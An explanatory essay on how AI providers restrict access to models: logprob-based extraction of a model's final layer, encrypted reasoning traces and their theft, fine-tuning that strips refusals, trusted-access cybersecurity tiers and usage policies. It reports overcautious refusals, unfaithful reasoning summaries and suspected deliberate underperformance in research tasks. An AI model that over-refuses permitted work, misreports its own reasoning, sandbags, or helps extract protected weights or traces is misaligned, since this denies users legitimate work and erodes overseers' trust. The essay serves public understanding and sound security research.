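The last step in a typical language model is a matrix multiplication:

```
z = Wh
```

Here h is a list of d numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text so far. W is a matrix with V rows and d columns, and z is the list of V scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The number d, called the hidden dimension or width of the model, is far smaller than V. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

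In a toy model with V = 3, d = 1 and W = (2, 1, −1), the scores are (6, 3, −3) when h is 3 and (1, 0.5, −0.5) when h is 0.5. The scores keep the ratio 2 : 1 : −1 whatever the input, so they lie on one line in three-dimensional space. Someone who saw only the scores could work out that d is 1 and that W is some multiple of (2, 1, −1).

The same holds in higher dimensions. Every list of scores is a sum of the d columns of W, weighted by the entries of h. If we put n lists side by side in a matrix Z, then Z = WH, where the columns of H are the corresponding values of h. The rank of Z is the largest number of its columns we can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others, and it cannot exceed d. As we collect more lists, the rank normally rises until it reaches d, so the value where it stops gives the hidden dimension. Rounding errors blur the stopping point only slightly. For Pythia-1.4B,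 an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues estimated 2,047.

The collected scores also determine W, up to multiplication by an invertible d × d matrix G. Because Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h), W and WG can produce exactly the same scores, so the scores alone don't determine which one the provider uses. This method works only for the last layer because the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps.

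The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned the scores for all V tokens in a model's vocabulary. But customers who could see some logprobs and set a logit bias could work out the missing scores.

### What the researchers recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed that the dimensions they found were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
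|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect the newer models, the researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's dimension. They had measured between 4,600 and 4,650 but assumed that faulty outputs had inflated the result, since developers usually choose powers of two. Known models with a dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so the team guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion for each token.

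This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the parameters of a commercial language model through its API, but it did little direct harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the next one. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model.

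### From a narrow fix to no probabilities at all

Carlini's group had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combined logprobs with a logit bias. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

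The attack is still possible after the fix, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much without combining the two features. They also considered adding noise to the scores, which could make them less useful, and adding fake dimensions so that a model looks wider than it is. Limiting the combination was a milder step, since most builders could still use whichever feature they needed.

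Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might do better to leave the leak open, because customers could use it to check on them. The d-dimensional space that a model's scores occupy identifies the model. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. The contract-summary company from the first section could use this test to check whether its provider had put a new model behind the old name. The researchers tested the idea on saved versions of an open model and found that an output matched only the version that had produced it.

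OpenAI has since gone much further than the 2024 fix. GPT-6 Astra does not support logprobs at all, according to the *Changelog* for 3 September 2026. The change began with earlier models. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs, though GPT-5.1 still returned some.

The changelog gives no reason. The 2024 attack is a poor explanation, since OpenAI had already addressed it with a narrower change. Probabilities can help competitors with distillation and can leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the 20 highest scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details of an input that nobody had asked the model about. The reason may also be technical. A reasoning model has often settled on its answer before it starts writing the final text,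 so the probabilities in that text may be a poor measure of its confidence.

### Why OpenAI hid its models' reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. If a shop's AI assistant refunded the wrong order, the shop's programmers could read the trace to see whether the model had misread the customer's message or the database result. Researchers also read traces for signs that a model intends to deceive its users.

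OpenAI has hidden the full trace since it announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary. API customers saw neither the trace nor a summary but still paid for the hidden tokens, which the software developer Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation for hiding the model's reasoning from users. The company wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, for example to detect whether the model was manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train it to keep its reasoning polite or within policy, and it didn't want to show users reasoning without that training. OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed.

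Within days of o1's release, users reported that OpenAI had emailed them warnings after they asked the model about its reasoning, according to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*. One said that using the words "reasoning trace" was enough to trigger a warning.

Competition seems to have loosened the policy a little. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that displayed its full reasoning. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) reports that OpenAI began to show more of its o3-mini model's reasoning in February 2025, and that the earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong.

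Unlike API customers, builders who run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes this reasoning as meant for analysis and safety research. OpenAI tells builders not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the builder's private instructions. A similar rule could let API customers debug their products without exposing the public to unfiltered reasoning, but it would not satisfy OpenAI's commercial concern, since competitors can be API customers too.

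### How well the hiding worked

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now encrypt the reasoning records that builders store and send back with each request, and sometimes add a readable summary.

In July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered readable reasoning from models of all three companies (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). They had no originals to compare it with, but on 120 programming problems the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported. The cryptographer Matthew Green had disclosed an underlying weakness in May. By his account, the providers did not acknowledge that it had any security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues reported their results, all three companies acknowledged the report, and the attacks stopped working.

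The recovered text partly supports the case for hiding reasoning. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about how thieves steal certain cars but output only advice for car makers. The visible answer was harmless, but the reasoning described several theft methods.

Reasoning traces are also valuable to anyone who wants to copy a model. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on answers from GPT-5.4 mini. The small model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test when trained on the answers alone, and 76.0% when also trained on an approximation of the reasoning, which the researchers had reconstructed from the visible answers and summaries. A copier can therefore get some of the benefit even when the provider keeps the trace secret.

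Hiding the reasoning also creates risks for customers. Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI agents, and they can't remove secrets from text they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs and found at least one sensitive item in the hidden reasoning of 328 of them. In logs from real users, as opposed to test runs, they found 62 API keys and 33 passwords. A recurring cause was a request to clean up the log before sharing it, because the model would list the secrets in its reasoning while working out what to delete.

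The summaries that providers offer instead of reasoning traces are not always faithful. On a mathematics competition problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical solution with triangles and coordinates. In the recovered text, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before trying to derive it. A teacher or auditor reading the summary would have thought the model had solved the problem from scratch. Panfilov and colleagues report many unfaithful summaries but did not measure how common they are.

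OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, now forbid customers to try to "extract protected reasoning through unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards". The policies don't define "protected reasoning", but the ban appears among rules against using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI's stated concern is that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is a real safety argument, but it doesn't distinguish a company copying a model from a researcher checking whether a summary of the reasoning is accurate, since both would have to recover the same text.

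### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's examples. OpenAI has offered several kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies inputs with good answers. In direct preference optimization, the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, which suits matters of taste such as tone. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and the goal is expert performance in a narrow field.

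Many builders can get what they want by writing better instructions, but some cannot. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one builder describes using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters. Instructions and reference documents had not been enough to give a character a consistent personality.

The best-known safety risk of fine-tuning is that it can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. The model then followed almost any harmful instruction. Because of this risk, Shevlane's account of structured access includes controls on modifying a model as well as on using it. A provider that offers fine-tuning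 can screen the training examples and test the resulting model, but this costs money and can miss problems.

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. They can use their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on 14 January. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned in the first days of January will therefore normally be usable for less than two weeks, though OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running longer.

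OpenAI has not cited safety as its reason for winding down fine-tuning. One customer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that the company wanted to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, blamed a shortage of computing power. The schedule fits these explanations better than an urgent safety problem, since active customers kept access for eight months after the first notice. The service was also out of date by May, when, according to the second discussion, customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini.

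Builders who still need fine-tuning have alternatives. Tessl (2026), a software company, reports that business customers can fine-tune Google's Gemini models through its cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can also fine-tune an open-weight model. The character builder could reuse its training examples for this if people wrote them, but OpenAI's new rules may forbid using examples written by GPT-4.1 to train a replacement.

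### What closed interfaces cost researchers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that sending prompts and reading the answers is not enough to establish that a model is safe. An auditor with access to the model's parameters and internal calculations can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and can study how it arrives at an answer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has dangerous abilities that its refusals hide. The paper argues that auditors should also see information about the model's development, such as the training data and internal test results.

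The three features gave ordinary customers only a small part of this access. Using just a paid account, Qi and colleagues showed how easily fine-tuning removed refusals. Outsiders will no longer be able to run that experiment through OpenAI's self-serve platform once it stops taking training jobs. They also cannot use logprobs to check whether OpenAI has changed GPT-6 Astra without telling anyone.

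Providers can reply that research is still possible with their agreement. OpenAI lets customers use its models for research and evaluation and can exempt chosen partners from some rules, but it bans "unsolicited safety testing". Both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered researchers free API credits, which make ordinary access cheaper but don't add the withheld features.

The 2024 extraction study shows that permission can work well. OpenAI let Carlini and colleagues attack its models, confirmed their results and fixed the flaw before they published. In return, they kept the size of GPT-3.5 secret. The arrangement worked because both sides wanted the flaw fixed. A provider has less reason to approve a study of whether it quietly replaces models or publishes misleading summaries, and it needn't explain a refusal. The researchers tested only OpenAI's models because they had no advance permission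 to test other companies' production models.

Providers could give outsiders more access without giving away their newest work. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors study a model in depth under technical, physical and legal safeguards that stop them from taking a copy. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider no longer encrypting the reasoning of older models. Competitors would gain less from an old model's reasoning than from a new one's, and any customer could compare the summaries with the original reasoning. However, problems that appear only in the newest models would stay hidden for longer.

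## Capabilities limited for the public and opened to approved users

A provider can sell the same model with tight limits to the public and looser limits to customers it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic do this mainly for cybersecurity, because a web browser's maker and a criminal could both use a model to find the same flaw in the browser.

### How one model becomes several products

A provider can limit a model during training by leaving a skill weak or teaching the model to refuse requests it could carry out. It can also put classifiers around the model to block risky requests or reroute them to a weaker model. Identity checks let the provider lift some of these limits for approved customers. The provider can immediately switch off a classifier for one account, but it has to train another version of the model to remove a trained refusal.

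*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how much each layer of safeguards blocks. OpenAI counted how often its models answered advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login check or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, answered 1.5% of them with every safeguard on. When OpenAI turned off the classifiers, as it does for approved customers in its lower tier, the figure rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of Sol, answered 95.0%.

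Trained refusals therefore did nearly all of the blocking on this test. But OpenAI wrote the test and chose requests from the riskiest end, so the classifiers may matter more in ordinary security work.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, the retrained version, beat Sol on one benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Sol did better on a harder benchmark when each attempt was limited to 300 turns, and was also better at finding flaws and writing them up. Much of what approved customers gained in August 2026 was permission to use skills that the public model already had.

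GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has stronger skills as well. According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model developed working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. But OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than Sol, so the comparison does not show how much weaker the public version of Astra is than GPT-6 Cyber.

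### Getting into OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its trusted access scheme in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In May it added a specialised model (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red also covers authorised attacks, such as breaking into one's own network to find its weak points.

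Suppose a bank wants its security team to use GPT-6 Cyber. The owner of the bank's OpenAI account makes the request, because OpenAI tells ordinary members in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* to go through the owner. OpenAI may ask about the bank's security expertise, the work it plans, the account it will use and evidence of its identity. It also weighs the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

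A person working alone can apply only for Blue. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device used to prove who is signing in. OpenAI then disables password sign-in, which makes the approved account harder to steal.

Approval opens different things at each level:

| Access level | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
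|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access | No access |
| Blue | Reduced refusals | Standard safeguards | No access | No access |
| Red | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals | Access | Access with separate approval |

Red is open only to businesses, with a few exceptions, so an independent researcher gets no extra freedom with the newest general models. OpenAI plans to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue customers also.

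After the bank is approved, its account owner must still enable Daybreak for a particular project and group of employees. To get the looser limits, the bank's software must then set `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_red` in its requests. For GPT-6 Cyber, the requests must also come from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief who copied the bank's API key could use the model only from inside the bank's network.

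OpenAI gives less detail about what it logs. It names monitoring as one of its controls but does not specify, in its overview of Daybreak, which records it keeps or for how long. Approval does not include Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store a customer's prompts and answers. A bank that already has this arrangement must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

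Approved users still need monitoring because an identity check only establishes who the customer is, and an approved employee can still attack a system without permission. The model may also take actions that nobody authorized. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment, and advises customers to run them in isolated environments and have risky actions reviewed before they happen.

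### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser limits, through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

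When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, it gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme run with the US government. When public users asked Fable 5 about certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

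The safeguards affected some fields much more than that average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. Its rank fell from second to 94th. The safeguards could have constantly interrupted a tutor for biology students but might never have affected a tool for writing marketing copy. Anthropic has since announced, on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, changes that substantially reduce false positives in biology.

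Rerouting limited the damage in other work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The success rate was 17.6% where the safeguards sent responses to Opus 4.8. Builders are usually better off with a weaker answer than with none, as long as they know which model wrote it.

### Why most blocked requests can be innocent

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, customers send a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and a filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter blocks 90 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is an attack.

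If *b* is the share of all requests that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *w* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, the calculation is:

```
malicious share of blocked requests = b*c / (b*c + (1 - b)*w)
                                    = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999)
                                    = about 0.9%
```

Catching every attack would raise the share of blocked requests that are malicious to only about 1%. Reducing wrongful flags helps far more, but for half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 legitimate requests.

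The filter may still be worth having. It blocks about 111 legitimate requests for every attack it stops, so it does more good than harm if the average attack is more than 111 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked request. An attack that shuts down a hospital would easily meet that threshold. Blocking a general description of malware might not be worthwhile, since the reader could find one elsewhere.

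Trusted access is meant to reduce wrongful blocks without loosening the filter for everyone. If 6,000 of the 9,999 wrongly blocked requests came from security companies and the provider approved all those companies, 3,999 wrongful blocks would remain. The filter would still stop 90 attacks, provided no attacker got approval or stole an approved account.

A provider needs to act against accounts as well as single requests, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each request had an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, an attacker would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through in ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can learn from each refusal.

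### The restricted releases of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their schemes themselves, but in June 2026 the US government began to decide who could use their newest models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

Officials had grown worried after Anthropic warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described the companies' participation as voluntary.

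Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days, the administration issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline. A ban based on nationality is hard to apply to a service open to the public, because ordinary accounts do not have to record the user's citizenship, let alone the citizenship of everyone who uses a product built on the model.

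On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the customers, who numbered about 20. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. Restoring Mythos first makes some sense if the government cared most about who was using a model, since Mythos had a short list of known users and Fable was meant for everyone.

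Both companies later widened access. Anthropic states on its product page that it has restored Fable 5, and OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards. Staged releases continued, however. In August, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released Astra in September, it did not open all of Astra's cybersecurity capabilities equally.

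OpenAI accepted the June restriction as a temporary step but did not want it to become "the long-term default". It argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it stayed below the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI conceded that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools. Anthropic, which was also fighting the Pentagon in court, said it was "pleased" with the partial release of Mythos and would work with the government to restore Fable. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was partly to blame because he had alarmed Washington about Mythos in April.

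Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing "company by company" who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint would apply even if the models were dangerous, because a customer left off the list had no published standard to meet. The roughly 20 approved companies could also start building on GPT-5.6 Sol before their competitors.

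Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. If he is right, Fable's users lost two weeks of access in a shutdown that protected nobody. His claim is hard to check because O'Brien's report does not include the government's evidence, and Stamos is also an executive at an AI security company. Comparing a model with public alternatives is still a good test for any restricted release, since withholding a model prevents harm only to the extent that attackers lack a comparable substitute.

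### Limits on AI research skills

A limit on hacking mainly targets criminals, but a limit on AI research can also affect the provider's competitors. Anthropic's safety reason for limiting AI research is that methods for controlling stronger models may fall behind if AI greatly speeds up the development of those models.

Fable 5 launched with a hidden version of this limit. Anthropic originally said it would make the model less effective at work on frontier language models, for example by altering the prompt or changing the model's internal calculations, without notifying users or switching them to another model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic later revised the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, and now describes these safeguards as no longer different in nature from Fable 5's others.

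The hidden version was worse for builders than an open refusal, because a company that receives a subtly weaker answer may conclude that its own idea has failed instead of trying another provider.

With Fable 5.2, Anthropic moved part of the limit into training, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The company reportedly held back the model's gains in the skills that could most directly speed up frontier AI development, such as optimising the software that runs on AI chips and improving the design of language models. Anthropic said these skills were roughly at the level of an earlier model, Opus 5.5, and that it had not limited traditional machine learning or research into how models work internally. A separate mechanism sends a narrow category of requests to Opus 5, and users can see when this happens. Hetzscholdt published the article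 under ChatGPT-6's byline, so its finer details deserve some caution.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the published summary. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. NanoGPT is software for training small language models. If the early version already had the training limit, the limit still allowed considerable progress in at least some AI research.

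According to Hetzscholdt, METR also encountered frequent refusals on a few AI research tasks, some from the model itself. METR searched the records of the model's work for deliberate underperformance and found no meaningful cases, but it acknowledged that it could miss a subtle case or a decision that didn't appear in the records. Undetected sabotage matters to researchers because they can't work around it as they can a refusal.

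Suspicions of sabotage spread anyway. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the company denies training Claude to sabotage work. It also cites Anthropic's own system card, which says that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The figure alone does not show why the model stopped, and a customer who often sees a model give up, and knows that the provider has deliberately weakened it in related areas, cannot easily tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary failure.

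### Claude Code and existing games

In late October 2026, game developers found that Claude Code had begun to refuse some of their projects. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Claude Code cited an instruction against reproducing games and stopped work. Anthropic had not announced a change or listed one in its changelog.

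According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2 November), Anthropic employee Addy Osmani said the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 to steer it away from recreating someone else's specific game, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids infringing intellectual property. Osmani said that work on original games should continue as before and that Anthropic was still adjusting the rule.

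An instruction in a prompt is quick to add but imprecise, because the model has to interpret it. The wargame developer reported that Claude Code kept working after the rule was apparently added, and refused only when asked to check whether the rule affected the projects. It then also refused in new sessions on the same code. One commenter suspected that notes or file history from the first refusal were influencing later sessions. If so, a developer could trigger a lasting block just by asking about the policy.

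Anthropic's support bot told the developer that the rule covered every customer. The developer appealed, asking for a rule aimed at actual infringement and a way for professionals to verify themselves. Another commenter replied that the work was unauthorised copying unless the clients held the rights to the games. This is a fair point, since owning a copy of a board game does not normally give someone the right to publish a digital version.

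Verification could help here, but it would have to work differently from a cybersecurity scheme. Daybreak's test is whether a company is a trustworthy defender, which depends mostly on the company itself. Permission to recreate a game depends on the game and the contract, so a studio might have the rights to one project and not the next. Anthropic would have to either examine documents for each job or accept the developer's word and act on complaints, as many websites do with copyrighted material.

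The two sentences are part of Claude Code's prompt, so they should not affect a builder who calls Opus 5.5 through the API with a different harness. The rule therefore applies mainly to people who use Anthropic's own product, and a determined copier could avoid it by switching tools.

### Whether restricting access has reduced harm

The best evidence for these schemes is what approved users have achieved. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber documented 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity, and Mozilla soon began to release fixes. OpenAI used the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of its protective barriers, and Google issued a fix. SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model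 took less than a day to solve problems that its researchers had failed to solve in weeks of on-and-off attempts with older models.

These results show that strong models help defenders, but not that restricting access to the models prevented attacks, because the same flaws might have been found just as quickly after a public release. OpenAI's argument depends on defenders finding and repairing flaws before attackers get similar tools. A provider could test this by publishing how many of the flaws found by approved users had fixes by the time a comparable model became public. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or central program, of a widely used operating system, and was still working on disclosure and repair in August. Early access protects users from those flaws only once they install the fixes.

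A provider could also publish how often it caught approved customers misusing their access, how many attackers it turned away, and whether those attackers went on to attack with another model. OpenAI's refusal rates don't include this information. They show that it is hard to get past the restrictions with a direct request, but they don't distinguish blocked criminals from blocked defenders. Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Providers can observe this problem more easily than the attacks they have prevented.

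### When the provider's own products escape the limits

The bank in the earlier example may use Daybreak to protect itself, but a start-up that sells security scans to banks may not build Daybreak into its product. OpenAI forbids customers to resell the access, embed it in a service or use it for outside users, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. The ban is sound on safety grounds because OpenAI has checked the start-up but not its customers, any of whom could be an attacker.

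OpenAI sells a security product, Codex Security, which investigates flaws in customers' software and checks the repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* presents it as part of the same set of defences as the GPT Cyber models. That does not establish that Codex Security runs with looser limits than a competing product could get. If it does, independent builders could match the service only with OpenAI's permission, and the safety rule would act as a barrier to entry. OpenAI could avoid this by vetting Codex Security's customers to the same standard it sets for partners, and by admitting partners that meet it.

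Limits on using models for AI research raise a similar problem inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes the company's judgement that Mythos 5.2 stays below its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic's staff use an unrestricted version, the limit slows outsiders but not the company's own research, where a dangerous acceleration is most likely to start. Anthropic can turn off rerouting for its own accounts at any time. A skill left weak in training would be weak for its staff too, unless they used another version of the model.

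A provider may have good reason to trust its own staff more than strangers because it can supervise them closely, but customers can't see whether it does. An evaluator such as METR, which already tests Anthropic's models before release, could run the same tasks on the public model and the version that staff use, then publish any differences in the results.

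## Usage rules and their enforcement

Filters and trained refusals act on one request at a time, but a usage policy covers the whole product, including parts the provider can't see. If an insurer uses a model to help decide whether to reject a claim, OpenAI's policy requires a person to review the decision. OpenAI can read the prompt and the model's response, but it has to rely on the insurer's word that someone reviewed the response before the insurer sent the rejection letter.

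OpenAI first dealt with this problem by reviewing products before launch. In 2022 it stopped these reviews and relied on monitoring instead. Since 20 November 2026 it has again required prior approval, but mainly for services that give other people direct access to its models.

### From approving products to watching traffic

The changelog on OpenAI's policy page begins on 26 February 2021, with a note that developers could not build generators for tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later, OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements. By that November the document, called "Use case guidelines", listed uses that OpenAI would almost always approve and uses that it did not allow.

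Builders at this stage had to submit a product for approval before launch. This kind of review can turn up facts that API traffic doesn't show, such as whether a chatbot is meant for children. But the reviewer depends on the builder's description, and the builder can change the product after approval.

OpenAI loosened its process for reviewing applications during 2022. In March it reorganised the guidelines as "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements. On 25 October it let builders launch without waiting, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring builders to register applications and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. OpenAI gave no reason in the changelog, but reviewing every product by hand would have become harder as the number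 of builders grew.

| Period | What a builder had to do | What OpenAI could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to October 2022 | Submit the product and wait | Its stated purpose and audience, before launch |
| 25 October to 9 November 2022 | Submit the product, but launch without waiting | The same, perhaps after launch |
| From 9 November 2022 | Follow the policy | What the requests and answers contain, and what outsiders report |
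| From 20 November 2026 | The same, but intermediaries need approval | Also how an intermediary controls its own users |

Builders could now launch the same day, but they could no longer be sure that OpenAI accepted their idea. Under the monitoring system, a company can spend a year on a product and only then learn that it breaks a rule.

OpenAI's usage policy became more general. In February 2023 the company merged its separate rules on products and content. It added guidance for particular services in January 2024, then replaced that guidance in October 2025 with one policy for all its products.

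### What the single policy asks of builders

A policy that covers both ChatGPT users and companies with their own products can leave it unclear who has to do what. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's policy banned giving people individual advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could ask OpenAI's tools for such advice just as before, and read the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

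The November 2026 version is aimed more clearly at builders. It forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional's involvement, and also forbids suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about a lease would not break this rule, but a company selling a lease-advice bot needs to involve a lawyer. The contract-summary company from the first section can probably list termination clauses without a lawyer, but it probably needs one if its software tells customers whether to terminate. The policy doesn't define how much involvement is "appropriate".

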